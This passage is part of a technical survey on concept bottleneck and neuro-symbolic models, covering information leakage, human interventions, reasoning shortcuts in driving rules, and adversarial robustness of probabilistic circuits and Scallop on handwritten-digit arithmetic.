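After training the ordinary network, Koh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recover the concepts from its internal activity. The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. A network that learned the bird concepts as an extra task, without a bottleneck, was the most accurate, at 83.8%, so the concept labels were useful in themselves and the restriction caused the drop in accuracy.

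The last column comes from a test in which each species had its own type of background during training, such as a forest path, and a different one afterwards. All the models lost a great deal of accuracy, but the concept models lost less, probably because many species share each concept, so no single background goes with "black wing". The background changes were not computed to fool the models.

Concepts can also reduce the number of examples a model needs. On knees, the sequential model did about as well with a quarter of the data as the ordinary network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues explain this with a simple linear model. With many training examples, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary model, is at most

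((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where d is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the answers and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answers, the ratio is at most 0.1. There was no comparable saving on birds. Even on knees, each of the fewer examples needed ten extra labels from a radiologist.

### Correcting a concept

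The models' most distinctive feature is that a person can overrule a concept and see the answer change. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) used a model that tells Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by six concepts. To use invented weights, suppose "striped chest" adds 2 points in favour of Savannah, "white throat" adds 1, and "warm-coloured eyebrow" subtracts 1.5. In a photograph of a Savannah sparrow, the network detects the white throat and a warm-coloured eyebrow but misses the stripes. The total is −0.5, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 0.38, for Savannah, so the model answers "Le Conte's". A user who sees the stripes can switch that concept on, which raises the total to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82, and the model then correctly answers "Savannah".

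Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. In the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, or roughly 0.06 of a grade per concept. In the bird task, they corrected one whole property at a time, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy rose substantially only after several corrections. They chose the properties in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* instead trains a policy to choose which property to ask about.

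The simulation assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that every bird looks typical of its species. Independent models gained most from corrections, because their final step had learned from true concept values. One jointly trained knee model with a small λ got slightly worse when given the true values, which suggests that its scores measured something other than the concepts they were named after.

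### Hidden information in the scores

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it names, which is called information leakage. Suppose two species both have striped chests, and a jointly trained network gives one a score of 0.7 and the other 0.9. The final step can use the difference to tell them apart, although a reader sees "striped chest" for both. Leakage occurs when the predicted concept Ĉ holds more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y) in the notation of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Scores can also leak information about one another.

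Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated leakage by training knee models with only one concept each. A model given the concept's true value had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the concept from the X-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. The concept alone could not have produced errors this low, so the single score must have carried other information about the knee. Independent and sequential models had errors close to those of the model given true values.

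Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. On birds, its accuracy is about 4 points lower than that of joint training. Another fix is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to graded scores, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that a weaker form remains with yes-or-no values. Concept embedding models instead describe each concept with a list of numbers to regain accuracy, but this tends to increase leakage, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

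Leakage scores also need careful reading. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed measuring the extra information that concepts carry about the answer and about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) used such scores and found that the extra information about the answer was 0.052 in a standard model and 0.098 in a concept embedding model. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but this was because it predicted the answer from the image and made almost no use of its concepts.

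Some researchers defend leakage because a model confined to an incomplete list of concepts can lose a lot of accuracy. That is a fair argument for using a leaky model as a classifier, but it does little to justify showing users the list as the reason for the model's answer.

### Concepts read from the wrong part of the bird

A concept score can also depend on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to find which pixels influenced each score. The score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the score for "leg colour" did not depend on the legs, even in independently trained models. They caution that heatmap methods may be badly suited to this kind of network.

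The labels are a plausible cause. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so a crow counts as black-winged even if its wings are out of view. A network can then score well by recognising the species from any visible feature and producing the attributes that go with it. This would reverse the intended order of reasoning and make the 97% concept accuracy less impressive than it looks. Bogani and colleagues met the same problem, so they hand-picked test photographs in which every concept was visible.

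The obvious remedy is to label individual images better, and detectors that draw a box around each feature can supply some of these labels. VLG-CBM, a model that learns from such boxes, can also train on cut-outs of the boxed regions, which makes it less likely to rely on the background.

### Whether people decide better

Readable concepts should help people notice when a model is wrong. Bogani and colleagues tested this with 705 people, who each classified ten emails as genuine or fraudulent, or ten photographs as one of the two sparrows. Everyone who received assistance had a model that was right on eight of the ten items. The table shows people's accuracy.

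| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Any help from the model was better than none on emails, and help with concepts was better than none on sparrows. But neither version with concepts was significantly better overall than the model's answer alone, and people who saw concepts were not much more accurate than the model, which was right 80% of the time by itself. Most encouragingly, when the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

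About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows with editable concepts to 86%, which was just statistically significantly higher than the 79% with the answer alone. People who choose to edit may be more careful, although Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference on emails. They suggest that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to check, such as stripes rather than an email's "operational tone".

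In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. Those who edited concepts were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who did not, which is no meaningful difference in so small a group. Only 14 of the experts' 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. The edits usually made the concepts more accurate but not the model's diagnoses, so the experts and the model probably relied on different features.

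In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Showing players the model's concepts, such as the value of the dealer's card, raised the accuracy of their moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with a good model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a worse one. Editing the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy further, and some players trusted the model too much. Together, these studies suggest that seeing concepts helps people slightly. The large gains in Koh and colleagues' simulation depended on someone who knew the true value of every concept.

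### Concepts without hand-made labels

Labelling 112 attributes for thousands of birds is expensive, and most fields have no such labels. Newer methods automate the work in three steps:

1. A language model such as GPT-3 proposes concepts for each category.
2. CLIP, the image-and-caption model, scores every training image against every concept. It turns the image and the text into lists of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.
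3. A final layer learns to predict the category from the scores.

LaBo feeds CLIP's scores directly to the final layer, while label-free concept bottleneck models train a network to reproduce them. VLG-CBM replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects matching a phrase.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, gave these methods the same concepts that experts had labelled and compared the results. On birds, the label-free model named species almost as well as one trained on expert labels, with F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.69. Its concept predictions were much worse, scoring 0.25 against 0.91, where 1 is perfect. VLG-CBM did better on concepts (0.79) but slightly worse on species (0.60). Some concept scores are lower than guessing should give on the measure named in the paper, so the ranking is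 safer to use than the exact values.

CLIP is one source of the trouble. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP scores images that contain a concept above images that do not, and found failure rates of 40% to 50%. CLIP seems to respond partly to what usually goes with a category, even when it is not in the picture.

A model with bad concepts can still give good answers. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains why with algebra. If the concept scores are weighted sums W_c·a of the image features a, and the final layer applies another set of weights W_f, the answer is W_f·W_c·a. The two matrices multiply into one, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called. Such models scored over 85% on 100 ImageNet categories both when the "concepts" were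 random strings of letters and when they were terms from Roman law.

Their repair puts a non-linear step between the image features and the concepts. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.5% to roughly 60%, so the choice of concepts now mattered. But 60% is far above the 1% expected from guessing. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired models still need testing for leakage.

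Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a more direct test using artificial pictures of single objects, whose known shape, colour and texture together determine one of 36 classes. They trained the concept layer in several ways and then computed the class either with a learned final layer or with the correct fixed rule. The fixed rule only works if each output of the concept layer matches its name, so that the "red" output indicates a red object.

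| Source of the concept labels | Learned final layer | Correct fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% randomly wrong | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on a very different kind of picture | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

The learned layer hid every fault, because it could adapt to whatever the scores happened to encode. Random labelling errors did little harm, while systematic ones did a lot. Schmalwasser and colleagues show why. Training on faulty labels c̃ still leads to the right concept if

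average over images of (c̃(x) − c(x)) · aᵢ(x) = 0

for every image feature aᵢ, where c is the true label. Random errors are unrelated to the features and cancel out. If a labeller reports a boat wherever it finds water, its errors go with the water features, and the network learns that "boat" means water. Grounding DINO's 4% is probably an extreme case, since it learned from natural photographs and these were geometric shapes on white. Its labels for real birds were much better, with 97% precision and 90% recall in Debole and colleagues' comparison.

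The fixed rule exposes bad concepts here because the experimenters know the true concepts and the rule separates all 36 classes. Looser rules allow reasoning shortcuts.

Concept layers work the same way on text. The email model in Bogani and colleagues' study fed the output of a pre-trained network to six small classifiers, one for each concept, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and combined their results with a linear formula. It was 92.3% accurate on its full test set. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites work that builds concept layers into large language models, including *Concept bottleneck large language models* by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues. Generating text is harder than classifying it, because a short list of concepts is unlikely to capture everything that determines the next word. A model could pass the remaining information through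 a side channel that bypasses the concepts, but Koh and colleagues warn that nobody can then cleanly correct a single concept, because the side channel may carry the same information.

### Recognising a species from its description

Named attributes first became popular in image recognition for a different purpose. Koh and colleagues trace the design to systems from 2009 for faces and animals, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. Attributes remained useful when a category had few or no training images. If the network gives attribute j a probability pⱼ, and a description lists which attributes a species has, the species' score is

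∏ⱼ pⱼ for attributes it has × ∏ⱼ (1 − pⱼ) for attributes it lacks.

Suppose the network assigns 0.9 to "red wing", 0.8 to "hooked beak" and 0.1 to "crest". A species never seen in training, with red wings, a hooked beak and no crest, scores 0.9 · 0.8 · (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.65. A species from the training set that differs only in having a crest scores 0.07. People still have to label the attributes on the training images and list the attributes of each species.

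CLIP removed most of that work. It compares a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a Savannah sparrow", so a new category needs only a name. Attribute lists therefore lost their main practical advantage for anything that people often name and photograph.

A description should still help with a species whose name rarely appears on the web, but CLIP does not reliably match descriptions to images. When LaBo used CLIP's scores for all 112 expert attributes and learned its final layer from labelled birds, its F1 score for species was only 0.27. Debole and colleagues attribute this mainly to LaBo's lack of a network pre-trained on birds. Whatever the cause, a general model that recognises many categories by name does not necessarily supply the accurate attributes that the older method needs.

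The newer methods therefore tend to use concepts to explain CLIP's zero-shot answers rather than to produce them. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) writes the match between an image and a category as a sum with one term per concept. To check the explanation, it removes the largest terms and measures how far the score falls. A fall is weak evidence that the explanation is right, because removing the largest positive terms from a sum always lowers it, even if a term named "striped" has nothing to do with stripes.

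### Attacks on the concepts

The ability to correct a model also makes it less secure. In the sparrow example, correcting one concept changed the answer, so an attacker who can flip that concept can change the answer back. Chen and Zhao (2025) report in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* that Sinha and colleagues found concept bottleneck models often answer wrongly after an attack disturbs their concept probabilities. Sinha and colleagues countered this with a form of adversarial training that keeps the concepts stable.

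Chen and Zhao studied what the final step can contribute. A neural probabilistic circuit has a network that recognises attributes and a probabilistic circuit, a structure that stores how attributes and classes occur together and can compute conditional probabilities efficiently. Its prediction is

P(y | x) = Σ_a [ ∏ₖ P(aₖ | x) ] · P(y | a),

where the sum runs over every combination a of attribute values. Let d be the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. Chen and Zhao proved that, if the attributes are independent given the image,

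E[ max d( P(Y | x), P(Y | x̃) ) ] ≤ Σₖ E[ max d( P(Aₖ | x), P(Aₖ | x̃) ) ],

where E is the average over images and each maximum is over the permitted altered images x̃. If an attack can shift the probabilities for colour by at most 0.10 on average, and those for shape and symbol by at most 0.05 each, it can shift the final answer by at most 0.20.

The circuit does not appear on the right-hand side, so in this sense the model's robustness depends only on the attribute recogniser. Chen and Zhao say that including the circuit does not reduce robustness. This is because the answer is a weighted average over attribute combinations, and averaging cannot enlarge a shift in the weights. But the theorem does not guarantee robustness when the recogniser itself fails. In Chen and Zhao's experiments, strong attacks reduced the recogniser's accuracy on the targeted attribute to nearly zero.

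Their improved version, RNPC, tolerates some of these failures in the way an error-correcting code does. Let d_min be the smallest number of attributes in which the usual descriptions of any two classes differ, and let

r = ⌊(d_min − 1)/2⌋.

RNPC assigns an unusual combination of attributes to a class if it differs from the class's normal combination in at most r attributes. Suppose a no-entry sign is normally (red, circle, slash), and an attack moves 70% of the probability from red to blue. Suppose also that the original circuit gives "no entry" full support for the red combination but only 0.1 for the unfamiliar blue one. The probability of "no entry" then falls to 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.37. If r is 1, RNPC counts both combinations towards "no entry", so the attack has almost no effect.

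The method worked well on pictures of five handwritten digits whose sum the model had to predict. Chen and Zhao used only combinations that differed in at least five digits, which makes r equal to 2. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 99.4% for the original circuit and 99.5% for RNPC. When an attack changed one digit by up to 0.11 per pixel, the original circuit's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. With two digits under attack, RNPC was up to 37 percentage points more accurate than the best other model. Its lead shrank when the attack targeted more than two digits.

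These tests favour the defence because the attacker targeted chosen attributes rather than the final answer, and the classes were unusually far apart. Many real bird species differ in only one or two features, which would make r zero and leave the defence unable to correct any errors. Under a strong assumption about the recogniser, Chen and Zhao also proved a much smaller upper limit on the effect of an attack for RNPC than for the original. With five digits the limits differ by a factor of 50,000, but they apply to a total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1, so most of that factor has little bearing on actual attacks.

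On traffic signs, RNPC did no better than the original circuit, and the advantage of both circuits over other concept models shrank as attacks grew stronger. An attack on one attribute also damaged the recognition of others, apparently because the recogniser had learned to use one attribute as a shortcut to another. For instance, every diamond-shaped sign in the data was white, so the recogniser could infer colour from shape. Adversarial training of the recogniser reduced the effect of an attack on other attributes and put both circuits ahead of the other models again, though the other models had not been adversarially trained.

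## Driving by the rules with the wrong concepts

A network that applies correct rules to its concepts can still give the right answers when some of those concepts are wrong. This limits the use of fixed rules as a substitute for the expensive concept labels that the bird and knee models needed. If wrong concepts always led to wrong answers, training on the answers alone should correct the concepts too. Driving is a natural test because many of the rules already exist. The BDD-OIA dataset pairs frames from real driving scenes with the right actions (move forward, stop, turn left or turn right) and with 21 yes-or-no concepts such as "road clear". In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained a rule-based system on the actions without the concept labels. It chose actions about as well as its competitors, but many of its concepts were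 wrong.

### Two networks with the same loss

A neuro-symbolic predictor computes the probability of an answer y for an image x as

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | c, K) · P(c | x),

where the sum runs over every assignment c of true or false to the concepts. The network supplies P(c | x). K stands for the rules, and if they allow only one answer for each assignment, P(y | c, K) is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, works this way and treats the concepts as independent given the image. Training raises the probability of the correct answers, so it needs no concept labels.

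In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the problem, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) reduce the driving rules to a single rule that the car stops exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. The car stops if both concepts are true (probability 0.18), if only "red light" is true (0.72) or if only "pedestrian" is true (0.02), so the probability of stopping is 0.92. If stopping is correct, the training loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.083.

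A second network that swaps the two concepts would give "red light" 0.2 and "pedestrian" 0.9. The three terms become 0.18, 0.02 and 0.72, and the sum is again 0.92. The two networks produce the same action and loss for every possible image, so no amount of training data can favour the correct one. This fault, called a reasoning shortcut, differs from leakage because the score represents a different concept altogether.

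The swap is harmless if the car only has to follow this rule. But suppose developers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. A pedestrian steps into the road and the light is not red. If the correct network gives "pedestrian" 0.95, the ambulance drives on with probability 0.05. The swapped network gives "red light" 0.95 and "pedestrian" 0.05, so the ambulance drives on with probability 0.95.

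### Counting shortcuts by hand

Marconato and colleagues' theory assumes that each image determines its true concepts g, and that the rules then determine a single answer β(g). A network that always reports the same concepts for the same situation amounts to a map α from true concepts to predicted ones. The number of shortcuts of this kind is

Σ_α 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data ] − 1,

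where the sum runs over all the maps the network could learn, and the −1 removes the correct one.

The simplified driving task has four situations: a clear road, a red light, a pedestrian, and a red light with a pedestrian. The car may go only when the road is clear. A map that fits the data must therefore send "clear road" to itself, but it can send each of the other three situations to any of the three. That gives 1 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut is the swap, and another reports a red light whenever the car has to stop and never reports a pedestrian.

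According to the theory, shortcuts arise from the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. Applying the formula to the same small task shows how much each factor matters.

| Change to the task | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 26 |
| Data: no frames with a red light but no pedestrian | 36 | 35 |
| Objective: different situations must get different concepts | 6 | 5 |
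| Rules: the network also learns the ambulance's actions | 4 | 3 |
| Architecture: each detector responds only to its own object | 1 | 0 |

Changing the objective does not rule out the swap, because the swap keeps all four situations distinct. The ambulance's actions do rule it out, since in an emergency they depend only on whether there is a pedestrian. The three shortcuts that remain in that row are wrong only about the colour of the light while a pedestrian is in the road, when the colour affects neither vehicle's actions.

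If M situations share an answer, they multiply the number of fitting maps by Mᴹ, so counting by hand soon becomes impractical. The tool countrss turns the conditions into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that even deciding whether a task has any shortcut is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking that no two concept values can be swapped is not enough to rule out shortcuts. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2 and the answer is the second value minus the first, modulo 3. Swapping any two values changes some answers, but replacing 0 by 1, 1 by 2 and 2 by 0 changes none.

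For DeepProbLog and similar systems, a count of zero guarantees that any network that fits the answers perfectly has the right concepts. The guarantee also requires that the reasoning step can't be fully certain of an answer while the network is split between concepts that imply different answers. DeepProbLog meets this condition, but some systems based on fuzzy logic do not.

Real networks are trained on limited data and make some errors. The overview describes a result by Wang and colleagues for systems that apply one detector to k objects in turn. If k copies of one concept value never give the same answer as k copies of another, the concept error is at most on the order of the answer error raised to the power 1/k. This bound is fairly weak. With two objects, an answer error of 1% only limits the concept error to about 10%, up to a constant factor.

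### Right actions and wrong concepts

Even when a count shows that shortcuts are possible, a network might still learn the right concepts by luck. Marconato and colleagues tested this on two small tasks whose training data contained every combination of concepts. One was to say whether the number of ones among three bits is odd, a task that *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) had already used to demonstrate the problem. The other was to add two handwritten digits. They trained DeepProbLog and two systems that put the rules in the training loss, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, until each had 30 runs with nearly perfect answers. All of these runs had learned a shortcut on the bits task, as had between 82.9% and 100% on the digits task, depending on the system. When the researchers made each network process its inputs separately, the share fell to zero.

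A driving scene is harder to divide cleanly into separate inputs. The table gives F1 scores on BDD-OIA, averaged over the four actions and the 21 concepts. The entropy term rewards a network for using all concept values about equally often.

| System | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| With an entropy term | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| With concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
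| With both | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Concept network trained on its labels alone, then fixed rules | 64.8% | 60.3% |
| Concept labels, learned linear final step | 70.8% | 62.1% |

Without concept labels, DeepProbLog predicted actions slightly better than with them, but concepts far worse. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene. Shortcuts probably explain only part of the low concept score, because full labels raised it only to about 60%. Some of those labels were also flawed, since in many frames where turning left was correct, the annotators had marked the concepts that would justify the turn as absent.

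In the last row, a model that learned its final step from data, with some extra unnamed concepts, did better on both measures than DeepProbLog with concept labels. On this dataset, adding the rules guaranteed compliance but did not improve accuracy.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built rsbench to make such comparisons routine. It combines adjustable tasks that allow shortcuts with measures of concept quality and the counting tool. They found that learning good concepts was far from solved, both for purely neural models and for models with rules. Shortcuts may also matter for security. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) found that models that had taken shortcuts were easier to attack than equally accurate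 models that had not. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in rule-based models, including one for driving.

### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts. In the worst case, every combination needs a label, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are up to 2,097,152 combinations.

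Marconato and colleagues compared remedies on a harder digit-addition task, whose training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. Each pair was either all even or all odd, so a network could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every training sum right. All the networks processed the two digits separately. The table shows their F1 scores on the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
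|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy term | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Concept labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Entropy term and concept labels | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

Without a remedy, DeepProbLog scored 85.1% on the sums and Semantic Loss 99.3%, but both got almost every digit wrong. Concept labels alone helped surprisingly little, presumably because they covered only some of the digits. Combining remedies worked much better for two of the systems, but no combination fixed Semantic Loss, whose best digit score was 61.5%. Semantic Loss predicts the sum with a separate neural layer, so it depends less on its concepts.

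Reconstruction adds a second network that redraws the input from the predicted concepts and some information about style. This stops the first network from giving two different digits the same name, but it can still swap their names, so the method's poor results here are unsurprising. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to driving, because a street scene is much harder to redraw than a digit and the network would first have to separate the pedestrian from the background.

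Training on several tasks at once worked best. On a small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog scored 0.0% on the digits when it learned only their sums and 37.6% when it learned only their products. When it learned both, it scored 99.8%. A sum of 9 allows several pairs of digits, but a sum of 9 and a product of 20 allow only 4 and 5. This approach requires a second set of answers, and someone has to find a task that separates the right concepts. The ambulance task would separate pedestrians from red lights, but there is no general method for finding such tasks.

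*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents a method that needs far fewer labels. Its network compares each input with prototypes, each of which is the average of a few labelled examples of one concept. If the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal features, labelling one example of each reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labelling everything. Pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars at night may not form a separate cluster.

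The overview lists which remedies have removed all shortcuts on which kinds of task. For BDD-OIA, it reports results for concept labels, prototypes, an entropy term, and a method that works backwards from the answer to guess the concepts, none of which removed all shortcuts.

### Showing which concepts are in doubt

BEARS, a method from 2024, tries to reveal the shortcuts rather than remove them. It trains several networks on the same answers, with a term in the loss that pushes them towards different concepts, and averages their predictions. Given a photograph of a pedestrian, one network might detect only a pedestrian and another only a red light. Both imply stopping, so the averaged system still stops, but "pedestrian" and "red light" each get a probability of 0.5. Both networks assign "green light" a probability near zero, so its average stays near zero too. A user can then see which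 concepts to distrust without anyone having labelled them.

A single network of the usual kind cannot easily represent this doubt. If it assigned each concept a probability of 0.5 and treated them as independent, the probability that neither was present would be 0.25, and the probability of stopping would drop to 0.75. Training penalises that drop, which pushes the network towards a confident choice that may be wrong. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) shows the same overconfidence on pairs of handwritten zeros and ones.

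According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, five to ten networks are enough for BEARS, and asking people to label only the most uncertain concepts removes shortcuts with fewer labels. A newer method, NeSyDM, replaces the group of networks with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, and it estimates uncertainty at least as well. Even when the networks in BEARS agree on a concept, it may be wrong, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

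Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, express uncertainty as sets of candidates, as COLEP did for road signs. Their method, COCOCO, starts with a set of answers and a set of concept combinations. It then deletes every combination that implies an answer outside the answer set, and every answer that none of the combinations implies. If each starting set contains the truth at least 90% of the time and the rules are correct, each final set contains the truth at least 80% of the time.

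One test was a digit-addition task designed to induce shortcuts. DeepProbLog's top prediction was right for 72% of the sums but only 13% of the digit pairs. An earlier method that left the concept set unrevised had to include all 100 possible pairs. COCOCO's sets averaged about 12 pairs and contained the true pair 90% of the time. Twelve candidates don't explain a prediction well, but they give a realistic idea of how little the network had learned about the digits from the sums.

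COCOCO needs some concept labels for calibration, and Bortolotti and colleagues cite BDD-OIA as a task with so many concept combinations that the method becomes slow. Logic can also shrink the sets only so far. If the answer set contains only "stop", the simplified driving rule excludes a clear road but none of the other three situations.

### Learned rules and pre-trained models

So far we have assumed that the rules are fixed and correct. A system that also learns its rules, or a concept bottleneck model with too few concept labels, can get both the concepts and the rules wrong in such a way that the errors cancel out. The overview reports that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind. Concept labels help less against them, because a network can learn the right concepts and still combine them by the wrong rule.

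Large pre-trained models might avoid some of these problems. To match huge numbers of images with captions, a model probably has to tell many colours, shapes and objects apart, which resembles training with concept labels on many tasks at once. But the bird comparison by Debole and colleagues showed how unreliable the resulting concepts can be. The overview also cites a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues of language models that name the concepts in a task and write a program to solve it. The models sometimes produced concepts that did not match the input but still led to accurate answers. Stein and colleagues call these "symbol hallucinations". They look like reasoning shortcuts, but a theory that counts the maps allowed by a fixed set of rules does not cover them, because the models write their own programs.

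### What a valid derivation explains

When the swapped network stops for a pedestrian, its derivation is valid: there is a red light, a red light means stop, so the car stops. Anyone can check how the action follows from the concepts. The derivation does not explain how the network got from the image to "red light", and that step is as opaque as in any other deep network. A passenger who sees no red light can still notice the false premise, which would be hidden if the network output only "stop".

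Guarantees have the same limit. The rule that a car cannot stop and move forward at once concerns only actions, so DeepProbLog can enforce it regardless of what the concepts mean. The rule that a car must stop for pedestrians links an action to a concept, so its guarantee covers only what the network classifies as a pedestrian. An engineer could formally prove that the swapped ambulance never drives on when "pedestrian" is true, but the ambulance would still drive at people in the road.

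## Adding handwritten digits: controlled tests of all three promises

A system with rules and an ordinary network usually differ in several ways, such as network size, labels and training. If one resists attacks better or needs less data, the rules may not be the reason. Two studies avoid this problem by giving both systems the same neural network and changing only the part that turns its output into an answer. Unlike KEMLP and NeuroShield, neither study adds a special defence, so both test what ordinary rules contribute. Richards and colleagues measured accuracy, robustness and how much data the systems needed, and Corallo and colleagues tested backdoors. Both relied heavily on arithmetic with handwritten digits, a task simple enough for researchers to trace where an error came from.

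### Scallop and its top-k proofs

Richards and colleagues wrote their rules in Scallop, a programming language for combining neural networks with logic. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) presents the language as a faster alternative to DeepProbLog, the system from the driving experiments. DeepProbLog has to consider every combination of concepts that leads to an answer, and five digits can add up to 22 in 6,000 different ways.

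Scallop calls each such combination a proof and keeps only the k most probable ones. The probability of a proof η is

Pr(η) = ∏ Pr(v) over all facts v in η,

where a fact is a statement such as "the first digit is 1", and its probability comes from the neural network. Scallop then computes the probability that at least one of the kept proofs holds.

Suppose there are two digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The network gives the first digit probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for those values, and the second 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A sum of 2 has three proofs: 1 + 1 with probability 0.35, 2 + 0 with 0.04 and 0 + 2 with 0.03. With k = 1, Scallop gives the sum a probability of 0.35. With k = 3, it gives the exact probability, 0.42.

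Scallop trains much faster than DeepProbLog. On sums of two digits, one pass through the training data took DeepProbLog about six hours and Scallop 72 seconds with k = 3. On sums of four digits, DeepProbLog took 40 days to process about 4,000 examples, while Scallop processed 15,000 in 77 seconds. With k = 10, Scallop took 72 minutes on the same task, and Li and colleagues recommend k = 3 as a good compromise.

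### Sums and counts under attack

The tasks in Richards and colleagues' digit experiments included adding the digits and counting how many of them were 3s or 4s. Both versions of the system process the images with a small convolutional network. In the neural version, this network turns an image into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a second, two-layer network learns to compute the answer. The other version replaces the second network with a Scallop program.

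The attacker knew the whole system, including the program, and could change every pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than 8/255. The attack took 100 steps. Richards and colleagues define attack success as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes. Any ranges for Scallop in the table cover k = 3 and k = 5.

| Task | Neural, accuracy | Neural, attack success | Scallop, accuracy | Scallop, attack success |
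|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 digits | 98.4% | 8.0% | 98.6% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Sum of 3 digits | 97.5% | 18.1% | 97.8% | 6.6–6.7% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 28.3% | 99.1% | 96.3–96.8% | 10.4–11.3% |
| 3s and 4s among 2 digits | 99.4% | 5.4% | 99.3% | 3.2–3.6% |
| 3s and 4s among 3 digits | 98.8% | 10.0% | 98.7–98.9% | 4.5–5.0% |
| 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5% | 31.4% | 98.1–98.5% | 7.1–9.0% |

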